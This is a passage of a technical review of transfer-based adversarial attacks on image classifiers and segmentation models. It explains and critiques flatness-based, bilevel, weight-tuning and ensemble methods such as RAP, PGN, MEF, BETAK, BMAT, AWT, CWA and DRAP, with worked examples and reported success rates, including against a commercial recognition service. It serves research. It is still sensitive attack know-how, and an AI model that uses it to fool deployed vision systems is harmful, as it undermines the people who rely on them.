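RAP compares losses and PGN compares gradients. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Deceptive Flatness*, define a measure for each. With their adversarial loss restated in terms of J, and r as the radius of the neighbourhood, these are

zeroth-order flatness: Ψ₀ = J(x + δ) − min over n of J(x + δ + n)

first-order flatness: Ψ₁ = r · max over n of ‖∇J(x + δ + n)‖₂

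Despite the name, lower values mean a flatter region. The two measures can rank candidates in opposite orders. Suppose the loss around one candidate is 8 + 0.05 sin(100n), a plateau with fine ripples, and around another it is 8 − 2|n|, a gentle peak. With r = 0.25, the plateau has Ψ₀ = 0.05 and Ψ₁ = 1.25, while the peak scores 0.5 on both. The plateau is therefore ten times flatter than the peak when measured by losses, but two and a half times steeper when measured by gradients.

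Zhang and colleagues use the term "deceptive flatness" for regions that look flat although the loss changes sharply nearby. They argue that RAP gets stuck in poor regions if its radius or steps are too small, and that PGN can settle on a deceptively flat spot. Under their definitions, Ψ₀ never exceeds Ψ₁ if the neighbourhood is a Euclidean ball, because the loss can't fall by more than r times the steepest gradient inside it. (For a max-norm box, the bound uses the sum of the gradient's absolute components instead of its Euclidean length.) A region with a low exact Ψ₁ therefore can't contain a large drop, but PGN can still miss one because it only samples the neighbourhood. If a sharp dip takes up 1% of the neighbourhood, 20 random points all miss it about 82% of the time.

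Their Adversarial Flatness Attack uses both measures:

maximise J(x + δ) − λ[βΨ₀ + (1 − β)Ψ₁]

With λ = 1 and β = 1, the two J(x + δ) terms cancel and leave the worst-neighbour loss, which is RAP's objective. With β = 0, the objective is PGN's, with penalty strength λr. Intermediate values of β use differences in loss to steer the search away from places where the sampled gradients happen to be small. Zhang and colleagues report better transfer than six earlier attacks on ImageNet-type images, and better results against a commercial image-recognition service. The full method also draws its inner samples in a more varied way, so these results don't show how much of the improvement comes from combining the two measures.

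Qiu and colleagues argue instead that zeroth-order flatness is enough. Their bound on the difference between the surrogate's loss and the target's has a term for every order of derivative, and the k-th term carries the factor ‖δ‖ᵏ/k!. If ‖δ‖ is far below 1, the higher terms shrink quickly. The max norm of δ is only 0.06 at a budget of 16/255, but its Euclidean length can be about 32 for a 299 × 299 image, and the factor then grows until k reaches about 32. Switching to the max norm doesn't solve this, because the gradient must then be measured by the sum of its absolute values over all pixels, which can be large. So the bound doesn't establish which order matters most.

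RAP does not use the points its inner search passes through between the current example and the nearby minimum. In *Prompting Adversarial Transferability via Path Flatness Attack*, Tao, Peng and Wang (2026) penalise low-loss points along this whole path and also measure flatness around the minimum.

### Mixing the worst case with an average

Qiu and colleagues compared worst-case and average-case attacks by measuring how much the gradient's direction changed from one update to the next. A similarity of 1 means successive gradients point the same way, and 0 means they are unrelated. The table lists these similarities with the success rates they report for the same models, ResNet-50 as the surrogate and Inception v3 as the target. FEM and TPA are their average-case counterparts to RAP and PGN.

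| Attack | Type of objective | Similarity of successive gradients | Success on the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAP | Worst case | 0.10 | 70.2% |
| FEM | Average | 0.38 | 89.4% |
| PGN | Worst case | 0.25 | 86.3% |
| TPA | Average | 0.88 | 60.5% |

The average does better in the first pair and the worst case does better in the second. Qiu and colleagues attribute this to a balance between two problems. A search for worst cases keeps jumping between unrelated weak points, while an average can follow one direction for too long and settle early. The two attacks with middling similarity did best, as we would expect if this explanation were right, but a comparison of four attacks that differ in many other ways isn't enough to establish it. PGN is also a doubtful example of a worst-case attack because it samples its neighbours at random.

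Their own attack tries to combine the two. The original version, neighbourhood conditional sampling, maximises the average loss minus a multiple of its standard deviation. For a small radius, the standard deviation is about r‖g‖₂/√3, so subtracting it amounts to a gradient penalty like PGN's. In the experiments its weight was only about 0.0006, which makes it close to irrelevant. In August 2025, a revised version dropped it and introduced Maximin Expected Flatness (MEF):

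maximise over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε the minimum, over centres c within R of x + δ, of the average loss within r of c

MEF thus scores an example by the worst average loss over any small region near it. The radii are R = 32/255 and r = 2.4/255, with a budget of 16/255. Since R is twice the budget, the search area for any δ contains every image the attacker could submit, including the clean one. An exact solution would have the same problem as RAP with a large radius.

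The algorithm reverses the roles that averaging and search have in the objective. It draws 20 random points within R of x + δ, shifts each by r, and averages the gradients at the shifted points, so it averages over the wide area and searches the small one.

The shift is also not clearly a search for low loss. To avoid computing extra gradients, Qiu and colleagues reuse those from earlier steps. Their simplest rule moves each point against the previous gradient, as an approximate worst-case search should. A refined rule, which transferred better, moves the point along the sign of the latest gradient minus the one before, so the latest gradient enters with the sign that raises the loss. MEF keeps that sign and extends the rule with a running total of older gradients, which raised success by about ten percentage points in their tests.

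According to a theorem in the original version, the family's objective reduces to RAP's worst-neighbour loss if there is a single sample, which makes the standard deviation zero, and the sampling radius equals the radius of the inner search. The match is only approximate, because the inner search is centred on a random neighbour and can reach points twice as far from x + δ as RAP can. Setting the sampling radius to zero would make it exact. A companion theorem recovers PGN when there is no inner search and the sampling radius is small.

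MEF computes one gradient per sample, so it needs 20 gradients per step where PGN needs 40. Qiu and colleagues tested both on 1,000 ImageNet-type images with four surrogates and undefended targets. Over ten steps, MEF averaged 89.93% success with half as many gradients as PGN, which averaged 88.18%. With 20 steps, which matched PGN's gradient total, MEF reached 94.84%. The ten-step comparison is cleaner because the longer run also gave MEF twice as many updates of δ.

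In a smaller test on 100 images, they replaced the reused gradients with a proper inner search of one to four steps. Success fell to between 84% and 90%, even after 100 outer steps, whereas reusing gradients, which takes less computation, reached 90% to 98% within ten. Qin and colleagues had found instead that more and finer inner steps helped RAP. Their tests used targeted attacks and a different radius, so the results don't strictly conflict, but a more accurate worst case is evidently not always better.

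### Keeping the loss high

According to *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling*, ordinary momentum attacks tend to find high, narrow peaks, while attacks that average over random neighbours find flatter regions but with a lower maximum. In its plots of the surrogate's loss, PGN produces a flatter surface than random sampling alone but a lower peak. The paper suggests that random neighbours give unstable gradients, whose average points only roughly towards the best part of the flat region.

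Gradient-guided sampling changes where the neighbours lie. Each outer step begins at the current example and draws neighbours one after another:

neighbour i = x + δ + |p| · sign(gradient at neighbour i − 1)

Here p is fresh random noise, |p| is its size at each pixel, and the product is taken pixel by pixel. Each pixel therefore moves a random distance in a direction set by the previous gradient. The attacker then averages the gradients and updates δ with momentum. Using only the latest gradient to set the direction lets the sampling recover quickly from poor samples. If the direction came from the sum of all previous inner gradients, a few poor early samples could skew all the later ones. Like plain averaging, the method computes one gradient per neighbour, but it has to process the neighbours one after another.

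These neighbours lie uphill from the current example, while RAP's lie downhill. In their own papers, both methods improve on the momentum attack, and so does MEF, whose shifts follow neither direction consistently. All three take gradients at points around x + δ instead of at x + δ itself. The inner perturbation doesn't have to be the worst case for this kind of attack to transfer well.

In the table, m is the number of sampled neighbours and T the number of inner steps.

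| Attack | Inner rule | Quantity the attacker tries to raise | Gradients per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| EOT | Random changes from a fixed distribution | Average loss | m |
| RAP | T steps downhill from x + δ | Loss of the worst neighbour | T + 1 (9 when T = 8) |
| PGN | Random neighbours, each with a short step back | Loss minus a gradient penalty | 2m (40 when m = 20) |
| MEF | Random neighbours, each shifted using earlier gradients | Average loss of the worst small region | m (20 when m = 20) |
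| Adversarial Flatness Attack | Lowest loss and steepest gradient nearby | Loss minus a weighted sum of Ψ₀ and Ψ₁ | Depends on how the attacker approximates Ψ₀ and Ψ₁ |
| Gradient-guided sampling | Neighbours in sequence, each uphill by the previous gradient | Average loss over the guided neighbours | m |

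## What is gained by learning the starting perturbation or adapting the surrogate?

RAP, PGN and MEF use an inner perturbation to decide where to take a gradient, then discard that perturbation. Other attacks keep their first perturbation and build a second optimisation on it. Some also change the surrogate's weights during the attack.

### Enlarging the effect on a hidden layer

A deep network processes an image in layers, and each layer turns the output of the one before into a new list of numbers, its features. The Intermediate Level Attack (ILA), from Huang, Katsman and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancing Adversarial Example Transferability with an Intermediate Level Attack*, takes a finished adversarial example x′ and looks for a perturbation that shifts one layer's features further in roughly the same direction. If F(x) stands for the features at the chosen layer, the attacker solves

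maximise over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε the dot product of F(x + δ) − F(x) and F(x′) − F(x)

The second run restarts from the clean image and uses x′ as a guide to direction, not as a starting perturbation. The perturbation in x′ usually takes most of the pixel budget, which leaves little room to move further in the same direction. The budget doesn't directly limit how far the features in a hidden layer move, so a different perturbation of the same size may shift them much more.

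The dot product lets the attack deviate slightly from the guide's direction if this makes the shift sufficiently larger. Suppose a layer has two features and x′ shifts them by (3, 1). Repeating this shift scores 3 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 10. A shift of (5, 0) scores 15, although its direction is slightly different. A shift of (0, 8) is the longest but scores only 8, because its direction is very different from the guide's.

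Huang and colleagues compared 20 steps of momentum I-FGSM with 10 steps of momentum I-FGSM followed by 10 steps of ILA. With a ResNet-18 surrogate on CIFAR-10, switching to ILA improved transfer, reducing the accuracy of three other networks from 33.8%, 35.1% and 45.1% to 30.6%, 30.4% and 37.7%. However, it made the attack less effective on the surrogate, whose accuracy rose from 5.7% to 11.3%.

The attacker can choose the layer without testing on a target model. They run ILA on each layer, measure how much further than x′ the result shifts the features throughout the network, and pick the latest layer that still produces a peak. This rule found the best layer for three of the four surrogates when the guide came from momentum I-FGSM.

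The quality of the guide also matters. When Huang and colleagues replaced x′ with an example made to fool all four of their networks, ILA transferred better, especially from early layers. A real attacker couldn't build that guide, because doing so requires access to the target networks. But an attacker with a second model of their own could use that model to improve the first perturbation.

### Learning a starting perturbation from a second model

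BETAK, short for BilEvel Transfer AttacK, does this. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing Generalized Transfer Attack with Initialization Derived Bilevel Optimization*, use one or more extra models as stand-ins for the target. Write J_S for the surrogate's loss, J_P for the stand-in's, and φ_k for the perturbation after k steps of an attack that starts from s. The lower level is an ordinary attack on the surrogate:

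φ₀ = s, then φ_{k+1} = Π( φ_k + α∇J_S(x + φ_k) )

The upper level scores the result after K steps:

maximise over ‖s‖∞ ≤ ε the value of J_P(x + φ_K(s))

With several stand-ins, the attacker averages their losses. To improve the starting perturbation s, the attacker needs the gradient of the upper-level score with respect to s, called the hypergradient. It measures how a small change in s would change the stand-in loss after the attack on the surrogate has run.

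The chain rule gives it one step at a time. Leave out the projection for now, and let H_k be the matrix of second derivatives of J_S at x + φ_k. If φ_k moves slightly, φ_{k+1} moves by the same amount plus α times the resulting change in the gradient, so the derivative of one step is I + αH_k, where I is the identity matrix. Over K steps,

hypergradient = (I + αH₀)(I + αH₁) … (I + αH_{K−1}) ∇J_P(x + φ_K)

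The attacker computes this from right to left, starting with the surrogate's gradient at the final adversarial example and carrying it back through the steps, which needs only matrix–vector products. A pixel that the projection holds at its limit passes no gradient back. BETAK omits the sign function from its lower-level steps because it would eliminate the second derivatives, as it does in RAP's inner loop.

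### Why BETAK shortens the path

The influence of the start can fade with each step. For a single pixel with surrogate loss 2 − 0.1(z − 4)² and α = 1, each step closes a fifth of the distance to the peak at z = 4. Changing s by 1 therefore changes the result by 0.8 after one step, 0.11 after ten and 0.01 after twenty. If the stand-in's gradient is 3 at all three results, the hypergradient falls from 2.4 to 0.32 and then to about 0.03. If the loss curved upwards by the same amount, each step would instead multiply the influence of the start by 1.2, giving a factor of about 38 after twenty steps.

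BETAK moves the starting perturbation s along the sign of the hypergradient, so shrinking every component of the hypergradient equally would not change the update. For a real image, the hypergradient shrinks in some directions and grows in others, and a few of the growing directions can dominate. The attack may also overfit to the surrogate as it continues, and its later steps are then a poor guide for choosing s.

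BETAK therefore checks the stand-in's loss after each lower-level step and backpropagates only from the step where this loss is lowest. Each update of s then raises that lowest loss. With K = 10, shortening the path in this way made little difference. With K = 20, the unshortened version had lower success on some targets than it did with K = 10. The shortened version with K = 20 did best overall, and its backward pass took less time than that of the unshortened version with K = 10.

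A shorter path also makes the method simpler in effect. If the first step is chosen, the hypergradient is (I + αH₀)∇J_P(x + φ₁), which for small α is close to the stand-in's own gradient near s. Learning s then resembles an ordinary attack on the stand-in, followed by an attack on the surrogate.

In one comparison, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate and a budget of 8/255, the baseline was PGD with BPA, which changes how gradients pass back through the surrogate. BETAK raised success over this baseline by 18.0 and 15.0 percentage points on the two stand-ins, Inception v3 and Inception-ResNet v2, and by an average of 6.6 points on seven other networks. The improvement extends to models that played no part in the attack, though three of the seven are robustly trained versions of the stand-ins' own designs.

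The 53.41% increase reported in the abstract is a relative gain on one of these three, where success rose from 18.20% to 27.92%, or 9.7 points. The baselines didn't use the stand-ins, so the comparison can't separate the effect of learning s from the effect of using two more models.

### Learning the start while adapting the surrogate

Liu, Guo and Gao call their attack Bilevel-Minimax Adversarial Transfer (BMAT). It also learns s from a stand-in, but changes the surrogate's weights ω during the inner attack. In terms of J, the inner problem is

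maximise over φ the minimum over ω of J_S(x + φ; ω) + τJ_S(x; ω)

The perturbation raises the surrogate's loss while the weights adapt to lower it. The second term, weighted by τ, keeps the surrogate accurate on the clean image. This is a very short course of adversarial training on the images under attack, and the idea is that a more robust surrogate has gradients that other models share. The attack goes as follows:

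1. Set φ to the current s and restore the surrogate's original weights.
2. Take a few inner steps (five or ten in one of the experiments). Each uses one backward pass to get the gradients for φ and for ω, then updates both.
3. Compute the stand-in's gradient at x + φ and convert it into an approximate hypergradient.
4. Move s along the sign that raises the stand-in's loss, and project it back into the budget.
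5. After two or three rounds of steps 1–4, run an ordinary attack on the surrogate from the learned s, and submit the result.

BETAK has to store the inner steps to carry a gradient back through them. BMAT avoids this by using only the end point. Let A be the matrix of second derivatives of the inner objective with respect to φ, B the matrix of mixed derivatives with respect to φ and s, and v the gradient of the outer objective at the end point. The attacker solves a linear system for h,

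(A + ρI)h = v

and takes Bᵀh as the hypergradient. The small constant ρ keeps the system solvable. The attacker uses the conjugate gradient method, which never forms A and needs only its products with vectors.

### The theory and the algorithm

The linear system comes from the implicit function theorem, which describes how an exact inner solution moves when the outer variable changes the inner objective. In BMAT, s only sets where the search begins and doesn't appear in the inner objective. Strictly speaking, B is therefore zero and so is the hypergradient, just as the influence of the starting point shrinks to zero in the one-pixel example.

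Liu, Guo and Gao define the inner result as the outcome of a limited number of steps, and this outcome does depend on s. In BETAK, that dependence is the product of I + αH terms, but the linear system doesn't contain this product. The printed formula also lacks the theorem's minus sign.

Both problems would disappear if the code used A in place of B, which treats a change in s as an equal change in φ. For small ρ, the hypergradient would then be roughly v, and each update would move s along the sign of the surrogate's gradient at the end of the inner attack. This rule is reasonable and takes little compute, but it would make the linear system almost redundant.

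Their convergence theorem has a similar gap. It bounds the average squared hypergradient over T outer steps by

C/√T + (error in the hypergradient)² + (error in φ)² + (error in ω)²

The theorem assumes step sizes that shrink as T grows, and its error terms may not go to zero. A separate bound on the inner error grows with the number of inner steps, so it doesn't show that those steps approach a solution. In practice, BMAT takes two or three outer steps and updates using gradient signs. Even if the theorem applied, it would cover progress on the surrogate, not success on an unseen target, so the case for BMAT has to rest on its experiments.

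### Does the gain come from the extra model?

The main classification tests use ResNet-50 as the surrogate, Inception v3 as the stand-in and ten targets, three of them transformers (networks that treat an image as a collection of patches). Liu, Guo and Gao added BMAT to 24 combinations of existing attacks and report an average relative gain of 23.28%. They calculated the gain for each target and then averaged, so targets that the baseline rarely fools count heavily. In absolute terms, average success rose from 13.4% to 18.4% with PGD and from 20.9% to 29.2% with momentum I-FGSM.

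More steps alone don't explain the improvement. Over the ten targets, PGD averaged 13.4% with 10 steps, 14.1% with 20 and 13.7% with 40. BMAT reached 17.2% with 20 steps and 18.6% with 40, counting both the inner steps and the final attack. That count leaves out the stand-in's gradients and the linear systems, but BMAT also did better than PGD, RAP and BETAK in a separate test that limited backward passes.

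To test whether the extra model was responsible, Liu, Guo and Gao replaced Inception v3 with a Bayesian version of the surrogate, a ResNet-50 with randomly sampled variations of its weights. They ran this version with plain PGD and with MBA, an existing attack from the work that supplied the Bayesian surrogate. The table gives average success over the ten targets, calculated from their results.

| Base attack | Without BMAT | BMAT, Inception v3 as stand-in | BMAT, Bayesian ResNet-50 as stand-in |
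|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 13.4% | 18.4% | 18.9% |
| PGD with MBA | 16.4% | 20.4% | 25.3% |

BMAT clearly doesn't need a second network design. The first row is less impressive than it looks, because almost half of the gain from the Bayesian surrogate comes from one target, MobileNet, where success rose from 36.6% to 63.2%. MBA alone had already raised success on MobileNet to 57.2%, and success on one of the transformers barely changed. The second row is better evidence, since the baseline already uses MBA and BMAT still adds 8.9 points and improves success on every target. However, the baseline did not get the same extra computation in this test, and sampled weights provide some of the variety that a second model would.

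How well the attack works on a given target still depends on the choice of surrogate. In tests on semantic segmentation, where a model labels every pixel, a transformer surrogate strengthened the attack on a different transformer but weakened it on most of the convolutional networks, an older design that scans an image with small filters.

The segmentation results also separate the effect of learning the starting perturbation from that of adapting the surrogate's weights most clearly. The measure is mean intersection over union, the overlap between predicted and true regions, and a lower score means a stronger attack. The surrogate is the convolutional network DLV3-R50.

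| Attack | DLV3-R101 (convolutional) | Segformer (transformer) | Setr (transformer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum I-FGSM | 9.55 | 32.99 | 43.38 |
| With a learned start | 3.96 | 29.78 | 44.42 |
| With a learned start and adapted weights | 4.54 | 28.53 | 42.61 |

Against the convolutional target, the learned starting perturbation accounts for nearly all the gain, and adapting the surrogate's weights slightly reduces that gain. Against the transformers, adapting the weights improves the attack by one or two points, and the learned start alone makes the attack on Setr weaker than the baseline.

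By default, BMAT's final attack uses the original surrogate. In another ImageNet test, with a Bayesian surrogate, keeping the adaptation on during the final attack raised average success from 46.5% to 49.3%. The baseline, which combined momentum with random resizing, scored 39.5% and took 0.35 seconds per image, compared with 1.49 and 1.62 seconds for the two versions of BMAT.

### Perturbing the weights instead of the input

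Adversarial Weight Tuning (AWT; Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2025, *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability with Adversarial Weight Tuning*) adapts the surrogate without learning a starting perturbation. At each step of the attack, AWT adds the surrogate's loss on the current adversarial example to its loss on the clean image. It then takes one step of sharpness-aware minimisation, which briefly perturbs the weights to raise this total before adjusting them to lower it, and uses the adapted surrogate to update the adversarial example. AWT restores the original weights after the attack and needs no training data.

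The argument for AWT is that a target with different weights acts like the surrogate with a slightly altered input. Chen, Feng and colleagues state this as a proposition about very small weight changes. The proposition is nearly trivial, because a network whose weights barely change gives nearly the same output on the same input. It doesn't cover separately trained networks, whose weights may be very different. *Consensus-Robust Transfer Attacks via Parameter and Representation Perturbations* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) perturbs the surrogate's hidden features as well as its weights, to allow for models that represent the same image differently.

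AWT's experiments are more persuasive because the full attack updates the image with the same kind of neighbourhood sampling as PGN, at the same settings. Comparing the two therefore nearly isolates the effect of the weight tuning. These are averages of the success rates that Chen, Feng and colleagues report for a budget of 16/255 and ten steps.

| Surrogate | Targets | PGN | AWT |
|---|---|---|---|
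| ResNet-50 | Nine transformers | 52.9% | 61.7% |
| ResNet-50 | Four convolutional networks | 77.8% | 81.9% |
| ResNet-101 | Nine transformers | 64.9% | 69.5% |
| ResNet-101 | Four convolutional networks | 82.8% | 84.2% |

As with BMAT, adapting the weights helps most when the target's design differs from the surrogate's. The gain is smaller where PGN already does well. Adapting the weights adds only two backward passes per step to PGN's 40. However, different images need different weights, which makes it harder to attack many images together.

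Chen, Feng and colleagues also tested their explanation by measuring how much random changes to the surrogate's weights alter its output on finished adversarial examples. If stability explained transfer, the most stable examples should transfer best. AWT's examples were the most stable. But with ResNet-50 as the surrogate and a moderate amount of noise, PGN's examples were less stable than those of VMI, an older momentum attack, even though PGN fooled one transformer 49.2% of the time and VMI 28.6%. They attribute this mismatch to the small number of random samples, but weight tuning may instead improve transfer for some other reason.

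## How do these attacks compare with attacks on several models at once?

BETAK and BMAT use a second model to choose the starting point for an attack on the surrogate. An ensemble attack instead raises the loss of all its surrogates together, in the hope that an image that fools them all will also fool an unseen target.

### Averaging the models

With n surrogates, the simplest objective is the average loss:

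maximise over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε the value of (1/n) · [J₁(x + δ, y) + … + Jₙ(x + δ, y)]

Averaging the models' gradients gives the same attack as averaging their losses, unless the attacker first scales each gradient to a common length. The attacker can also average the models' logits, the raw scores a network gives each label before turning them into probabilities, and compute a single loss from the averaged scores.

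Averaging losses gives the models unequal influence. With two labels, the gradient of a model's cross-entropy loss is scaled by one minus the probability the model gives the correct label. This factor is 0.01 for a model that gives the correct label a probability of 0.99, but might be 0.9 for a model that the attack has already fooled. Most of the averaged gradient can therefore come from models that are already fooled. Averaging logits applies the same factor to every model. Chen and colleagues average logits in most of the attacks they compare, because doing so performs better.

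An ensemble allows for a different error from the one RAP allows for. RAP measures how one model's loss changes when the input moves, while an ensemble measures how the loss at one input changes from model to model. Suppose an attacker can change two pixels by u and v, each between −1 and 1, and two surrogates have the losses

J_A = 6 + 2u + 3v

J_B = 6 + 2u − 2v

Each model misclassifies the image if its loss exceeds 7. Both losses are 6 on the clean image, so both models classify it correctly. The average loss, 6 + 2u + 0.5v, is highest at u = v = 1, where A's loss is 11 but B's is still 6, so maximising the average fools only A. At u = 1 and v = 0, both losses are 8 and both models are wrong, although the average is lower (8 against 8.5).

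Running RAP on A alone wouldn't reveal that B responds to the second pixel in the opposite way. A's loss has the same slope everywhere, so the loss at the worst neighbour is always 5ε_n lower and the best choice is still u = v = 1.

A second model can sometimes replace an inner perturbation, though. In the earlier example of a narrow peak and a broad one, averaging the surrogate's loss with a copy shifted by 0.3 gives 7.3 at the narrow peak and 7.7 at the broad one, so the average favours the broad peak without any search for flatness.

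### Weighting the model that is hardest to fool

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attack Generation Empowered by Min-Max Optimization*, replace the equal weights with an inner optimisation:

maximise over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε the minimum over w of w₁J₁(x + δ, y) + … + wₙJₙ(x + δ, y)

The weights can't be negative and must add up to 1, so they lie in the probability simplex. The inner variable is now this list of model weights instead of a second perturbation. For a fixed δ, the weighted sum is lowest when all the weight is on the model with the lowest loss, so the attacker maximises the loss of whichever surrogate is hardest to fool. In the two-pixel example, this gives u = 1 and v = 0.

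The attacker can alternate between changing δ to raise the weighted loss and shifting weight towards the models with the lowest losses. Shifting the weight gradually helps, because putting it all on the harder model at each step would make v keep jumping from one side of zero to the other. In the example, weights of 0.4 on A and 0.6 on B make the effects of v cancel (0.4 × 3 = 0.6 × 2).

This objective gives a guarantee similar to RAP's. If the target's loss at x + δ is a weighted average of the surrogates' losses there, it is at least as high as the lowest of them. RAP's guarantee covers a target that behaves like the surrogate at a nearby input. An unseen network may not meet either condition.

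Wang and colleagues report that learned weights improve significantly on uniform averaging when attacking an ensemble of models, several images that share a perturbation, or several transformations of an image. In the last case, the weights replace the fixed distribution that EOT averages over. The weights also indicate which models, images or transformations are hardest to attack.

Concentrating on the hardest model can also mean fooling fewer models. If B's clean loss were 4 instead of 6, no choice of u and v would fool both models. The min-max solution would be v = −0.4, where both losses are 6.8 and neither model is wrong. Averaging would still give v = 1, which fools A. An attacker who includes a very robust surrogate may therefore fail to fool easier targets by trying to fool it.

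### The Common Weakness Attack

The Common Weakness Attack (CWA) is the full method from Chen and colleagues, whose sharpness-aware step keeps both its backward and forward moves. It also changes how the attack combines the surrogates. Write x′ for x + δ, pᵢ for the peak of model i's loss nearest to x′, and Hᵢ for the matrix of second derivatives at that peak. Close to the peak,

Jᵢ(x′) ≈ Jᵢ(pᵢ) + ½(x′ − pᵢ)ᵀHᵢ(x′ − pᵢ)

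There is no first-order term because the gradient at a peak is zero. The second-order term is zero or negative, and its size is how far the loss at x′ falls short of the peak. Chen and colleagues assume that the peaks are about equally high, so they try to reduce this shortfall. If flatness and distance are uncorrelated across models, its average is at most

½ × (average size of Hᵢ) × (average squared distance from x′ to pᵢ)

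A common weakness is a point where both factors, the curvature of the loss and the distance to its peak, are small. Suppose a one-pixel model has the loss 10 − (z − p)² and z is 2 away from the peak p. The loss is then 4 below its maximum. Halving the curvature reduces this gap to 2, and halving the distance instead reduces it to 1.

The sharpness-aware step addresses curvature. To address distance, Chen and colleagues consider the point where the average loss peaks. The surrogates' gradients gᵢ add up to zero there, so they pull against one another, and

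average squared distance ≤ −(2M/n) × the sum of gᵢ · gⱼ over all pairs of models

Here M is the largest squared norm of any inverse matrix Hᵢ⁻¹. The sum can't be positive at this point, and the closer it is to zero, the closer the peaks must be. But M grows as the loss surfaces become flatter, so improving the first factor weakens the bound on the second.

Each iteration of CWA goes as follows:

1. Compute the gradient on the averaged logits and take a step of size r that weakens the attack.
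2. From there, visit the surrogates one at a time. For each, take a step of size β along its gradient, scaled to a Euclidean length of 1.
3. Measure the total movement since the start of the iteration, and use its direction to update x′ within the budget.

The version with momentum accumulates directions in both the inner and the outer steps.

Visiting the models in turn can align their gradients without computing second derivatives. After a small step along the first model's gradient g₁, scaled to unit length, the second model's gradient is roughly g₂ + βH₂g₁. The gradient of the dot product g₁ · g₂ is H₁g₂ + H₂g₁, so the step provides the second of these terms, scaled by β. Reversing the order of the models provides the first. Because each step is scaled to unit length, the method encourages the gradients to point the same way, whatever their lengths.

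This argument holds only for a tiny β, but the main experiments used β = 50. Their images had 224 × 224 pixels and three colour channels, or 150,528 values, so a step of Euclidean length 50 changes a typical value by about 33 out of 255. That is about twice the budget, so clipping must remove much of the step. CWA also barely improved the measured alignment between gradients. The average cosine similarity between surrogates' gradients, where 1 means the same direction, rose from 0.185 with the ordinary momentum attack to 0.193 with CWA, and the average between surrogates and targets rose from 0.024 to 0.032.

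A simpler explanation is that every surrogate gets a step of the same length, so ordinary networks can't outweigh a robust one. Chen and colleagues themselves suggest that, with averaging, the other surrogates can outweigh the one that resembles the target.

### Flatter peaks or separate steps?

The main ensemble had four normally trained ResNets and two adversarially trained networks, one a convolutional network and the other a transformer. The table gives averages of the success rates that Chen and colleagues report for attacks without momentum, run for ten iterations with a budget of 16/255.

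| Attack on the six surrogates | 16 normally trained targets | 8 adversarially trained targets |
|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 69.8% | 29.8% |
| With the sharpness-aware step | 84.1% | 36.5% |
| With one step per model | 89.7% | 73.6% |
| With both (CWA) | 85.2% | 76.5% |

Visiting the models separately accounts for nearly all of the gain on adversarially trained targets. Adding the sharpness-aware step then raises success by about three points on those targets but lowers it by more than four on the others. With momentum and a budget of 4/255, adding the step lowered average success on the normally trained targets from 61.7% to 59.1% and made almost no difference on the rest.

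The results change when the surrogates are similar. Chen and colleagues repeated the test with momentum, using only four normally trained ResNets as surrogates, and included RAP.

| Attack on four ResNets | 16 normally trained targets | Three transformers among them | 8 adversarially trained targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAP | 83.4% | 56.9% | 36.8% |
| Sharpness-aware step | 87.2% | 67.7% | 36.6% |
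| One step per model | 86.9% | 55.0% | 36.8% |
| Both (CWA) | 86.4% | 53.1% | 36.7% |

CWA's large advantage on adversarially trained targets disappears without the two robust surrogates, so it came from using them well. Against the transformers, the sharpness-aware step alone does best, and CWA does worse than the ordinary momentum attack, which averaged 58.3%. Separate steps seem to help when the surrogates differ, and flatness seems to help when they are similar.

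### A reverse perturbation for each model

When RAP attacks an ensemble, it finds a single n that lowers the models' average loss. In the two-pixel example, this n reduces both pixels by ε_n. A's loss falls by 5ε_n, but B's doesn't change because the two pixels' effects cancel. B's loss would fall by 4ε_n at its own worst neighbour, where the second pixel increases instead. The shared n therefore doesn't measure how fragile the attack is on B.

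Model-Diversity-Compatible Reverse Adversarial Perturbation (DRAP), the method proposed in *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability*, gives each of K surrogates its own inner perturbation:

maximise over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε the average over k of min { J_k(x + δ + n_k, y) : ‖n_k‖∞ ≤ ε_n }

DRAP visits the surrogates one at a time. For each, it takes five inner steps to find n_k, computes that model's gradient at x + δ + n_k, adds it to a running momentum and updates δ. It then discards n_k and moves to the next model. Like RAP, it starts the inner steps late, after the first 25 updates. Each inner step is only 0.1/255, so n_k can't exceed 0.5/255. The budget in the untargeted experiments is 4/255, so DRAP avoids the problem of neighbourhoods large enough to contain the clean image.

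Most of the preparation is training the surrogates. The experiments start from five pretrained networks: two normally trained convolutional networks, a normally trained transformer, and one adversarially trained network of each kind. The attacker trains each network for another 40 epochs (passes through the training data) at a fairly high learning rate and saves a copy after every epoch. This gives 200 surrogates, and the attack uses each one once.

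### The transferability bound

The theory behind DRAP gives a lower limit on the average loss over a population of possible targets. Scale the loss to lie between 0 and 1, and write J_T for this average and J_S for the average over the attacker's K surrogates. Restated in terms of the loss the attacker raises, the theorem says that, with high probability over the choice of surrogates,

J_T(x + δ) ≥ min over ‖n‖₂ ≤ ρ of J_S(x + δ + n) − D/c₁ − c₂r − e

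The first term on the right is the worst-neighbour loss, which equals the surrogates' loss at x + δ minus its zeroth-order flatness Ψ₀. This term uses the same n for all the models. DRAP's average of separate minima can't be higher than this term, so the bound still holds if DRAP's objective replaces it.

D measures how differently the surrogate and target populations respond to adversarial examples that work well on the surrogates, and r is the highest average failure allowed for such examples. The constants c₁ and c₂ must meet a condition that depends on how the surrogates' losses vary. In the simplest version, D is the largest gap between the two populations' average losses on any of these examples, c₁ can be 1, and the term with r drops out. The last term, e, accounts for the attacker having only a sample of surrogates.

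The attacker can't calculate D without knowing the targets. Diverse surrogates are plausibly more likely to cover whatever weaknesses the targets have, but they don't guarantee a small D. The theorem also assumes that the surrogates are independent draws from one population, whereas the 200 models are successive copies from five training runs.

The sampling term is a bigger problem. For an image with N values, its main part is

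e ≈ √( N · log(1 + ε²/ρ²) / (4(K − 1)) )

The experiments use images with N = 268,203 values, K = 200 surrogates and a perturbation budget eight times the radius of the neighbourhood. If the theorem measures the budget and the radius in the same norm, e is more than 37, while the loss can't exceed 1. The bound then gives no information about how well an attack will transfer. Only experiments can show whether combining flatness with diverse surrogates works.

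### Results on the same surrogates

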